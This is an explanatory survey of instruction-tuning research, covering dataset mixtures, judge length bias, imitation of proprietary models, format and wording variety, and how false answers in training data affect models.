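Tülu had the best average on the six capability tests, at 45.2. ShareGPT, the best single collection, averaged 42.0. Tülu came first on only two of the tests, so its advantage came mainly from having no very weak result. A Flan model, for example, did well on MMLU but won only 3.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

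That average leaves out truthfulness, where Tülu scored 41.6 and ShareGPT alone 60.0. ShareGPT was ahead at all four model sizes, although the gap at 7B was under one point. The likely cause is the human-written part of the mixture, which by itself produced a model that scored 32.1 and rarely hedged. The human-written mixture also gave 76.9% toxic output, however, and adding the model-written collections reduced this to 0.1%, lower than any single collection achieved. Averaging the parts of a mixture therefore doesn't predict its behaviour, and a developer has to test each property separately.

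### What the AlpacaEval judge was rewarding

ShareGPT has the longest answers of the twelve collections, and the model trained on it has the highest AlpacaEval win rate. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the 13B models' win rates and the average number of unique tokens in their outputs. They then built a dummy judge that always chose the output with more unique tokens. Its win rates explained 91% of the variation in the win rates produced with GPT-4 as the judge.

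Length probably caused at least part of the wins directly, because when Dubois and colleagues changed only how much detail they asked one model for, its win rate moved by about 41 points. The correlation across models can't show this on its own, since better data might produce answers that are both longer and better.

Human ratings are another reason to treat win rates with caution. The 7B Tülu model had a higher win rate than a 65B model trained on the human-written mixture (48.6% against 43.4%), but people who judged each answer by itself found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. An acceptable answer had to meet the request without significant errors or repetition. The judge apparently preferred the smaller model for qualities that had less effect on whether its answers were usable.

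### Does imitation copy only the style?

Models trained on Alpaca, GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT learn to imitate a stronger model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) argued that such models pick up the stronger model's style much more than its knowledge. The researchers gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations and about 37,000 other ChatGPT answers from public sources, then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on them.

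About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitation models compared less favorably on accuracy in Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
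| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Training on its conversations made LLaMA less accurate, even as LLaMA's answers came to look more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Adding more imitation data did little to improve benchmark scores further, but using a larger base model improved them.

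The evidence on style is strong, but the drop on Natural Questions is harder to interpret. The test required an exact match with a short reference answer, so a chatty but correct reply could count as wrong. The last row of the table supports this reading. The model in that row was trained on about 6,000 examples with answers of only a few words, too few examples to teach many new facts but enough to teach the expected format. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops partly to a mismatch between conversational data and the tests.

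Wang and colleagues replied that they too had failed to match the strongest proprietary models. Even their 65B Tülu model averaged 56.7 on the capability tests, against 72.3 for ChatGPT. But because results differed greatly between their collections, they thought imitation could still improve models significantly if the data covered a wide range of skills and subjects.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each group ran MMLU. ShareGPT raised the 13B model's score from 42.3 to 49.3 when the prompt had no worked examples. With five examples, which is how Gudibande and colleagues ran the test, it raised the score only from 46.4 to 47.7. The examples already show the base model what kind of answer to give, so it gains less from fine-tuning. Changing the teacher made even less difference with five examples, as Alpaca scored 46.9 and GPT4-Alpaca 47.1. Flan still raised the score to 51.2 and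 Tülu to 51.9, so fine-tuning could bring improvements that five examples alone did not.

These results suggest that models learn habits more easily than facts by imitation. Habits such as avoiding toxic language and not repeating popular myths can be valuable, but it can be harmful for a model to adopt an expert's tone without the expert's knowledge.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found further support for this view with LLaMA-2 in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They reported that LoRA, which makes a restricted, low-rank change to a model's parameters, mainly altered how sentences began. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 had no significant effect on factuality ratings. On medical questions, a LoRA model trained on 1,000 general examples received higher ratings than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 52,000 medical examples.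 GPT-4 gave most of these ratings, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy than a check against known answers would be.

### Where WizardLM's data fits

The twelve-collection study didn't include WizardLM's data. In *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on WizardLM's data and on both versions of Alpaca, as baselines for a method of selecting examples. Their average covers the four tests shown here and three others. Their scores can't be compared with the 2023 figures because the test settings differ.

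| Training data (Llama-3-8B) | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HumanEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 20.0 | 52.2 | 42.8 | 28.1 | 47.4 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 41.0 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 53.6 |
| WizardLM | 56.0 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 56.6 |

Training on WizardLM's data led to much higher scores in mathematics and programming than training on Alpaca's. WizardLM's instructions are more complex, but it also has a stronger teacher model and more examples. GPT4-Alpaca differs from Alpaca only in having better answers, yet it scored 21 points higher on GSM8K and 12 points higher on HumanEval. WizardLM's leads over Alpaca were 36 and 17 points. On TruthfulQA, GPT4-Alpaca scored higher than WizardLM. Complexity may well have helped with reasoning, but this comparison can't isolate its effect.

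The differences were much smaller on Qwen-2.5-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, with averages of 65.2 for Alpaca, 69.0 for GPT4-Alpaca and 69.2 for WizardLM. On MixEval, a separate test based on real users' queries, WizardLM was level with Alpaca (38.2 and 38.3) and behind GPT4-Alpaca (40.2). Training on GPT-4's answers therefore gave better results than training on Alpaca's original answers on both base models, but WizardLM did not outperform GPT4-Alpaca on every measure.

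### Do the rankings hold on newer base models?

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this question in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, training more than 1,000 models. They mainly reported results for ten base models of about seven to nine billion parameters. In the main comparison, they fine-tuned each base model on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. Alpaca and UltraChat, a collection of conversations between two ChatGPT models, generally improved performance. LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, helped less. The Flan data made most results worse, but it came from a few question-answering datasets in an earlier version of Flan, not from Flan 2022.

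The "Alpaca" in this study is the cleaned version, in which most answers come from GPT-4. Its examples averaged 122 words, while the original's prompts and answers together average about 92 tokens. The good result is therefore weak evidence about the original answers and fits better with the earlier success of GPT4-Alpaca.

Some patterns held across base models, such as mathematics data helping with mathematics. Other effects depended on the model, and two datasets could complement each other on one base model but conflict on another. Harada and colleagues found that datasets with lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the base model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a loss of 0.60 gives a perplexity of 1.82. Low perplexity was the best general predictor of improvement, while similarity in meaning between the training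 data and the test predicted very little. These are correlations across only ten datasets, and low perplexity may accompany other advantages, such as a familiar format.

In a second check with larger training sets, Chatterjee and colleagues compared a 150,000-example sample of Tülu-v2 (the successor to the Tülu mixture), cleaned Alpaca and LIMA on five base models with one to eight billion parameters. With the standard loss, LIMA had the lowest average score on all five. LIMA's small size could explain that result, but not its weak performance in the study by Harada and colleagues, where every dataset supplied 1,000 examples.

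Tülu-v2 came first on four of the five base models, and cleaned Alpaca came first on the other, Gemma-2-2B. The gaps also depended on how much weight training gave to requests and answers. On Mistral-7B, Tülu-v2 scored 63.7 and cleaned Alpaca 53.2 with the standard loss. With the best weights for each dataset, the scores were 64.7 and 64.0. Chatterjee and colleagues chose those weights using the test results, so the improvement from changing them is probably somewhat overstated, but training settings can clearly account for much of a ten-point gap between datasets.

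Newer collections have also produced better models than those from 2023. *Infinity Instruct* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B trained on MAGPIE-Pro, an open dataset, did better in conversation than Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The model trained on Infinity Instruct's data scored higher still, though that dataset's developers ran the comparison.

The choice of base model often matters as much as the data. In the 2023 study, training on the Tülu mixture produced average scores of 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for LLaMA-2, all with about seven billion parameters. *OpenDataArena* (2025) compared leading datasets on three more recent models. Qwen3-8B had the highest median score in every subject area, usually followed by Qwen2.5-7B and then Llama-3.1-8B. Scores differed most between datasets in mathematics and programming, especially on Llama, and much less in general instruction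 following.

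## Does mixing task formats help with unseen tasks?

Mixing task formats usually helps with unseen tasks, but the gain varies widely between tests. In 2023, Google researchers removed one format at a time from a large training mixture and found that most scores on unseen tasks fell. In experiments, newer models also did better when trained on varied formats and wordings, though much of the gain was in consistency. A model that can answer a question becomes less likely to fail when a user rephrases it.

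### One question in four formats

A template is fixed text with gaps where the parts of an example go. With several templates, a developer can turn one question and its answer into training examples in different formats. The question below is invented.

| Format | Prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? | 16:15 |
| Few-shot | A film starts at 19:30 and lasts 100 minutes. When does it end? 21:10. A lesson starts at 09:15 and lasts 50 minutes. When does it end? 10:05. A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? | 16:15 |
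| Chain of thought | A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? Explain each step. | 85 minutes is 1 hour and 25 minutes. One hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and 25 minutes after that is 16:15. The answer is 16:15. |
| Inverted | Write a question about a train journey to which the answer is 16:15. | A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? |

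The zero-shot version gives the model practice in working out a task from the instruction alone. In the few-shot version, the model can infer part of the task from the worked examples, including that the answer should be only a time in 24-hour format. The chain-of-thought label includes the intermediate steps, so training raises the probability of each step as well as of the result. When the model later writes out such steps, it can use them to predict the final answer.

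Inversion changes which text the model learns to produce. Normally, only "16:15" counts towards the loss. In the inverted version, the question is the label, so the model must produce a departure time and a duration that fit together. Many other questions would be equally valid, so the single label is rather arbitrary. Inversion appeals to developers because it creates a new task from data they already have.

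### What happened when Google removed each format

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tested the ingredients of Flan 2022 with ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient and retrain the model. They used T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. The held-out tests were MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM, a much larger Google model, had scored below the average human rater. The researchers also tested T5-XL on five reasoning datasets, with prompts that ask for written steps, and on eight tasks from the training mixture.

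Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

| Training mixture | MMLU | BBH | Written reasoning | Tasks seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 73.8 / 74.8 |
| Without inverted tasks | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 73.8 / 74.1 |
| Without few-shot templates | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 72.5 / 62.2 |
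| Without chain of thought | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 73.3 / 73.2 |
| Without balancing of sources | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 71.2 / 73.1 |

Removing inverted tasks cut the zero-shot MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7 but made no difference to the zero-shot score on tasks seen in training. This is consistent with inversion mainly adding variety. The size of the drop is harder to explain, because several of the older collections inside Flan 2022 already contained inverted tasks. Longpre and colleagues created new ones only for the dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data, adding three for every ten ordinary examples. If the ablation removed only these, a modest part of the data had a large effect. The results have no margins of error, so some of the gap may come from variation between training runs.

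Removing few-shot templates cut the zero-shot MMLU score to 47.3 and the few-shot score to 38.7. Training on few-shot templates therefore helped mainly with few-shot prompts. The table contains exceptions to the claim in the paper's summary that mixing formats improves performance by 2% or more "in all settings". Without few-shot templates, zero-shot scores rose from 35.8 to 38.9 for written reasoning and from 26.2 to 27.6 on BBH. A developer whose users rarely supply worked examples might reasonably prefer the model trained without few-shot templates for reasoning and accept the three-point loss on MMLU.

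Longpre and colleagues also varied the share of few-shot templates in the training data. Including as little as 5% few-shot templates improved zero-shot performance, and including 10% or more zero-shot data improved few-shot performance. The best results came at different ratios between 10% and 90%, so a developer who mixes the two probably doesn't need to find an exact ratio.

### More tasks, and from where?

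The same team trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of the collection, from 8 tasks up to all of its roughly 1,800. On MMLU, scores grew about log-linearly with the number of tasks $T$:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_2 T$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model, and each doubling of $T$ adds $b$ points. Going from 8 tasks to 16 helps as much as going from 900 to 1,800, and the full range contains nearly eight doublings. Only the smallest model reached its best MMLU score before the end of the range.

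On tasks included in every subset, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, presumably because each task received a smaller share of the training. Larger models peaked at a higher number of tasks and declined less. Adding tasks can therefore be a poor choice for a small model that will only be used for a few known tasks.

Counting tasks is also a crude way to measure variety. By the paper's estimate, about 1,550 of Flan 2022's tasks come from one source, Super-NaturalInstructions. When Longpre and colleagues left that source out of an equally weighted mixture, the MMLU score fell by only half a point, from 47.3 to 46.8. Leaving out Flan 2021, an earlier collection with 62 tasks, lowered the score by 1.6 points, and leaving out T0-SF, the part of another public collection that doesn't overlap with Flan 2021, lowered it by 2.6.

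The researchers used these results to balance the sources, drawing more training examples from those that helped most. They ranked the sources by their contribution to MMLU and set the weights partly by intuition. MMLU's questions were not in the training data, but the researchers used its scores to choose the mixture, so the final MMLU result probably slightly overstates the model's ability. BBH is better evidence because they did not use it in the ranking. Balancing raised the zero-shot BBH score from 15.1 to 26.2.

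The 3-billion-parameter Flan model beat Meta's OPT-IML-Max, which has 175 billion parameters, on MMLU (50.3 to 49.1 zero-shot, 52.4 to 47.1 few-shot). Tasks alone don't explain this, since about 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML's collection are also in Flan 2022. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from mixing formats and from their more varied templates, which changed the position of the instruction, the separators and the layout of answer options. But the two base models also differ in design and pretraining, and no experiment separates these causes.

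### Many rules with few examples of each

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) uses an artificial task to isolate the effect of the number of distinct instructions. The model receives a rewriting rule and a string of letters, and has to replace the first match. For example, the rule "an → op" turns "banana" into "bopana".

They trained small models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch and kept the total at one million examples, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. They then tested every model on 100,000 examples with rules it had never seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule. Models trained on 1,000 rules or more succeeded, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules, probably because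 a model can memorise how to apply a few hundred rules separately, but with thousands it is easier to learn the general operation.

Several variations on the experiment complicate the role of the number of rules:

- **Rules that don't always apply.** If the string contains no match, the model should return it unchanged. Models trained on too few rules copied every string. The threshold stayed at around 400 rules.
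- **Rules of a narrow kind.** Some models saw only rules with a strict pattern, such as each letter repeated several times. However many rules they saw, their accuracy was zero on rules with a looser pattern. Combining two kinds of strict pattern didn't help, but combining three did, provided that there were well over 500 rules.
- **Uneven numbers of examples.** When a few rules supplied most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules did much worse. Models trained on 10,000 or more were barely affected.
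- **Varied strings.** In one test, the text to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times in each string. With 500 rules, a model trained on strings with one occurrence scored 0%, and a model trained on a range of counts scored 62%. With 200 rules, both scored 0%.

The last result suggests that variety in the inputs can partly make up for a smaller range of instructions, but only above some minimum.

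### How far do rewriting rules resemble language?

The experiment is well controlled because the researchers know exactly what counts as an instruction, every label is correct, and the amount of data stays the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordered lists of rewriting rules, known as Markov algorithms, can in principle carry out any computation. Rewriting is therefore a general operation, but a model that can apply one rule hasn't necessarily learned to summarise or translate.

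A more serious problem is that all the rules call for the same operation with different letters, so a new rule is arguably closer to a new arithmetic problem than to a new kind of task. The small models also had no pretraining, while a base model's pretraining text already includes summaries, translations and questions. The threshold of 400 should therefore not be used as a target for real collections. The general pattern, that a wider range of instructions helps more than extra examples of familiar ones, might still carry over.

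Zhang and colleagues looked for that pattern in pretrained models. Llama-2-7B could already replace strings, so they gave it the harder task of replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word with a simple cipher. The model learned only to leave sentences alone when no replacement was needed, until it was trained on enough instructions to learn the full operation. *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) adds an algebra test in which Mistral-7B had to apply identities such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$ to longer expressions. With the total fixed at 50,000 examples, training on more identities improved accuracy on new ones.

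The extension to programming is closer to ordinary instruction tuning. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) starts with 20,000 programming examples and replaces some of them with examples from Alpaca. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, replacing 2,000 raised the average programming score from 64.2 to 67.2, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5. The gain from 2,000 replacements came from HumanEval, where the model solved ten more of the 164 problems. Its score on MBPP, the other test, slipped from 75.7 to 75.4. A second base model, CodeQwen-7B, provides better support for mixing because it also did best with 2,000 replacements and improved on both tests.

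The best results depend on the mixture of general examples as well as the number. Replacing half of the Alpaca examples with chain-of-thought data helped CodeQwen when there were 2,000 or 4,000 general examples, but not when there were 3,000. This irregular pattern suggests that differences of about a point are partly noise. The researchers also used the test scores to identify the best proportions, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

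*ONLY-IF* also tests general-purpose models, using Mistral-7B and UltraInteract, a collection of problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Replacing half of 20,000 UltraInteract examples with OpenOrca, a broader collection, raised the overall average from 39.1 to 44.9. Most of this gain came from IFEval, a test of instruction following, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. The average without IFEval rose from 47.3 to 49.0. In a set of 60,000 examples, replacing a third with Alpaca raised the IFEval score by ten points but lowered the average of the other tests from 50.4 to 47.9. Broader data helped much more with following instructions than with the reasoning UltraInteract was meant to teach.

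### Does varied wording make a model more robust?

A model can learn a task and still fail when a user phrases it differently. According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), Gu and colleagues found in 2023 that altered instructions did little harm to an instruction-tuned model when the prompt included worked examples, but considerable harm when it didn't.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested whether varied wording in the training data helps. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from kinds of task not in the training data. The baseline used one template per dataset, while the comparison shown here used several, but only one in each batch (the group of examples behind a single parameter update). They scored the models' answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answers.

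| Base model | One template: average / worst wording | Several templates: average / worst wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.563 / 0.449 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.534 / 0.363 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.653 / 0.462 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 / 0.519 | 0.645 / 0.493 |

The two small models improved most, especially on the wording they handled worst. Part of the improvement came from longer training, since each extra template adds examples. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models on one template for about as many steps as with several, the worst-wording scores rose to 0.354 and 0.242, about a third and a fifth of the way to the scores from training on several. They didn't run this control on the larger models. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on several templates lowered the worst-wording score.

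After training, scores still depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. Averaged over the four models, the gap between scores on the best and worst wordings was at least 40% of the average score with every method. Two methods that add a term to the loss to make the model treat equivalent prompts alike usually did no better than varied data alone.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the listed options instead of having them write answers. By this measure, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on its worst wording was 42.9% after training with one template and 42.8% with several, and Llama-3.2-1B's rose only from about 40% to 42%. The varied templates seem to have taught the small models to write answers in the expected form more than to choose better ones. That still helps users, who see written answers, but it is a narrower benefit than a better understanding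 of unfamiliar tasks.

The paper also proposes a reason why batches should contain only one template. In the Llama models, templates for the same example pushed 57–64% of the parameters in conflicting directions, so some of the updates cancelled out. The evidence that this harms robustness is weak, because putting all the templates for an example in one batch slightly raised the score on the worst-performing wording for three of the four models.

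NVIDIA has used varied wording in a larger training programme. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that the accuracy of early Nemotron models changed by up to 15 percentage points when only the phrasing of a question changed. For Nemotron 3 Nano, developers used standard prompts for 25% of the mixture and varied ones for 75%. Sensitivity to phrasing fell by about half on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

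A single template doesn't always make a model brittle, though. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tests 12 models fine-tuned on one template to draw random numbers from a specified distribution. The test prompts rephrased the request as a question, put the parameters in a different data format or added an irrelevant sentence about the weather. All 12 fine-tuned models varied less across these prompts than their base models did. This is weak evidence about general instruction tuning, because the task is very narrow and a model that starts out performing badly has more room to vary.

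Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, separate the benefits of varied prompts from those of written reasoning. When the instructions changed, models trained on fixed templates still used the meanings they had learned in training, and varied prompts largely fixed this. Chain-of-thought labels helped models transfer to harder versions of a task, such as larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Models trained with both did best, matching or beating models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers instead of supplying them.

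### Can a model use the same knowledge in every format?

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite each of 11,842 exam questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. They then fine-tuned GLM4-9B on some of the questions and tested it on others. In one version of the training data, a random 30% of the questions appeared in all four formats. One control had the same number of training examples, but all of them were multiple choice.

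| Training of GLM4-9B | Correct in at least one format | Correct in all four | Accuracy on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| 30% of questions in four formats | 90.4% | 17.0% | 30.7% |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 34.2% |

The control rules out the amount of data as the explanation. Extra multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but did not improve performance on open-ended questions or consistency across formats. Similarly, the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with full format training but only to 6.8% with the control. The first column of the table is less informative because random guessing gets half of the true-or-false questions right.

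Using a larger model helped more than training a smaller one on varied formats. Without any fine-tuning, GLM4-32B answered 26.0% of the questions correctly in all four formats, more than the best 9B version did. Full format training raised this to 31.1%.

The test questions were new but used the same formats as the training data. On BBH, which contains different tasks, training on all four formats raised GLM4-9B's accuracy on open-ended questions from 23.4% to only 24.6%, while the multiple-choice control lowered it to 22.3%. The control did slightly better on multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks. Mixing formats evidently helped the model use its existing knowledge but improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks very little.

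This experiment links format variety to factual accuracy in a limited sense. Fine-tuning on one set of exam questions is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to another, so the rise from 26.6% to 34.2% on open-ended questions probably reflects better use of facts it had already learned. Liu and colleagues counted correct answers, but didn't measure how often the model produced a false answer when it lacked the knowledge, or give it credit for abstaining. A model trained on a wide mixture can improve on held-out exams and still repeat many falsehoods, as the 13B Flan model did, scoring only 33.4 on TruthfulQA.

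### Varied training data and varied answers

Fine-tuning on many tasks and formats doesn't necessarily make a model's answers varied. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) fine-tuned six general-purpose models on Alpaca and sampled several answers to the same prompt. It measured the overlap in words and phrases with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the answers are more alike.

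Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama-3.1-8B more repetitive on a set of short requests, raising its Self-BLEU score from 12.2 to 44.5. A judge model's quality rating also rose, from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5. The other five models also became more repetitive on these requests. On short stories, every model except Qwen-3-8B became more repetitive; Qwen-3-8B's score fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3. Alpaca covers many kinds of request but supplies only one answer per request, and the loss raises the probability of that answer over equally good alternatives.

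Whether this narrowing is a problem depends on the request. Someone who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, but someone who words a question about ethanol's boiling point in ten ways wants the same figure each time. Training on varied wordings is meant to produce this consistency. The diversity scores that developers use to choose training examples describe the data, so they can't show whether a model's answers will be suitably varied or consistent.

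Klypa and Cherednichenko also tried loss functions that preserve more variety. With the one they designed, Llama-3.1-8B's Self-BLEU score on short requests was 20.9 instead of 44.5, and its rated quality was slightly lower (4.0 instead of 4.2). Average accuracy on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Another of the loss functions reduced accuracy and produced the most varied and lowest-rated text. MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests, so they don't measure whether a model that writes more varied answers also makes more false statements.

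## How much harm do wrong answers in the training data do?

The damage depends on how many answers are wrong and on whether the errors form a pattern. In one controlled experiment, LLaMA 2 lost about five points on MMLU when half of its training answers were false, but scored worse than random guessing when all of them were. Data that teaches reasoning can contain many flawed examples and still be useful. But consistently bad answers in one field can make a model behave badly in others.

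### False answers in controlled doses

For *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) collected about 20,000 questions from nine datasets covering science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each multiple-choice question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation of the right answer and another defending a wrong option picked at random. The programming questions had no options, so Cho gave them wrong answers by swapping answers between questions.

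Cho could then change the share of false labels while keeping the questions the same. Any example with a false label at one level kept it at every higher level, which reduced the effect of chance. The table shows results for two 13-billion-parameter models.

| False answers in training | LLaMA 1, MMLU | LLaMA 2, MMLU | LLaMA 2, average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.7 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
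| 0% | 53.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| 25% | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| 50% | 48.1 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| 75% | 39.4 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| 100% | 26.5 | 19.7 | 45.7 |

LLaMA 2 lost everything it had gained from fine-tuning when a quarter of the answers in the training data were false. LLaMA 1 had gained more, and still did better than its untuned version when half the answers were false. The effect also varied by test. When LLaMA 2 was trained on the most corrupted data instead of the cleanest, its score fell by only 2.6 points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but dropped from 68.9 to 15.5 on a test of combining concepts.

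Raising the share of false answers from 75% to 100% lowered LLaMA 2's MMLU score far more than raising it from 0% to 75%. This may be because, on questions with four options, the data favours wrong options only when more than 75% of labels are false. If 50% are false and the wrong option is chosen at random, the right option is the label half the time and each wrong option about 17% of the time. At 75%, all four are equally likely, so the labels carry no information about which is right. The threshold is different for questions with more or fewer options, but one would expect a sharp drop near the end of the range.

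### What a score below 25% reveals

A model can score reliably below the 25% expected from guessing only if it has some information about which option is right, because it has to pick that option less often than a random guesser would.

Suppose a model recognises and avoids the right answer on a share $a$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

$$\text{score} = 0.25\,(1-a)$$

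A score of 19.7% gives $a = 0.21$. The model trained on clean data scored 57.5%. If it also either knew an answer or guessed, it knew about 43% of the answers. On these rough assumptions, the corrupted model avoided about half of the answers it could otherwise have given.

The training questions did not cover most of MMLU's subjects, so the model seems to have learned to choose wrong options in general. Asked whom to visit when sick, it picked an engineer and praised engineers' problem-solving skills. Cho describes this as intentional lying, but a learned rule such as "choose something other than the likeliest option" would produce the same scores without intent. LLaMA 1 stayed close to 25%, perhaps because it could answer fewer questions correctly before this training.

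Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on the clean data. Most scores recovered substantially, which fits the idea that the knowledge had survived, but the model didn't match one trained only on clean data. Cho calls the remaining gap minor. Cho reports no repeated runs, so part of that gap could be due to chance.

### Scattered errors in real synthetic data

Training sets are more likely to contain occasional mistakes that the teacher model stated confidently than deliberate falsehoods. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) examined such a set, made up of 2,274 conversations about studying abroad that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had generated. Hosen used them to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, and compared the result with the original on 50 new prompts.

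A judge model gave the original and fine-tuned models different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and the original scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive cases against official sources and found four confident factual errors by the fine-tuned model and none by the original. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that international students in Australia could join Medicare, the public health scheme, after at least six months. They generally can't, and their visas require them to hold separate health cover.

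One of the training answers contains the same false promise, with a wait of 12 months instead of six. The training data also contained errors similar to the other three, such as entry requirements for degrees that don't exist. The fine-tuned model's answers had become more similar to Gemini's, so a developer who measured only that similarity would have concluded that the training had worked.

A judge model found clear errors in 11 of 40 randomly sampled training answers (28%), or in 16 (40%) if less certain cases count. With so small a sample, the true rate could be well outside that range. In Cho's experiment, training on data with 25% to 50% false labels lowered LLaMA 2's MMLU score by three to five points. An average score is a poor guide to which falsehoods a model has learned, so even a small drop can come with harmful ones. A student who believed the false claim about Medicare, for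 example, could breach their visa conditions.

The matching errors make the data a likely cause but do not prove it. Hosen did not test whether the fine-tuned model remains accurate on topics where the training answers are right, which would have been the most informative test.

### When wrong answers matter little

The results differ for data that teaches mathematics and other reasoning. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of them, chosen either at random or with a filter. With random selection, the model averaged 41.6 on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. When the filter was a GPT model that rejected answers that failed its check, the average was 40.0, and the mathematics score fell from 64.8 to 61.4.

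For an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples, the same team compared versions with and without checks on the answers. Checking lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.1 to 64.5. One possible reason for the losses is that teacher models make more mistakes on hard questions, so removing wrong answers also removes hard questions, which are often the most useful for training. These experiments measure the effect of filtering, not of a known number of errors, so they can't show how many wrong answers it takes to harm a model.

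Other researchers have trained models only on solutions that ended in the wrong answer. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from solutions written by a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 50.0% after training on all the solutions, 53.5% after training on only those with correct answers, and 50.3% after training on only those with wrong answers.

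Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, made a similar comparison using traces from one Gemma model. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59% after training on traces with wrong answers, 58% after training on traces with right answers, and only 39% after training on correct solutions written by people. The human solutions were also less like the text a model would produce. Having a model paraphrase them raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 17% to 20%. The comparison with human solutions therefore partly reflects differences in style.

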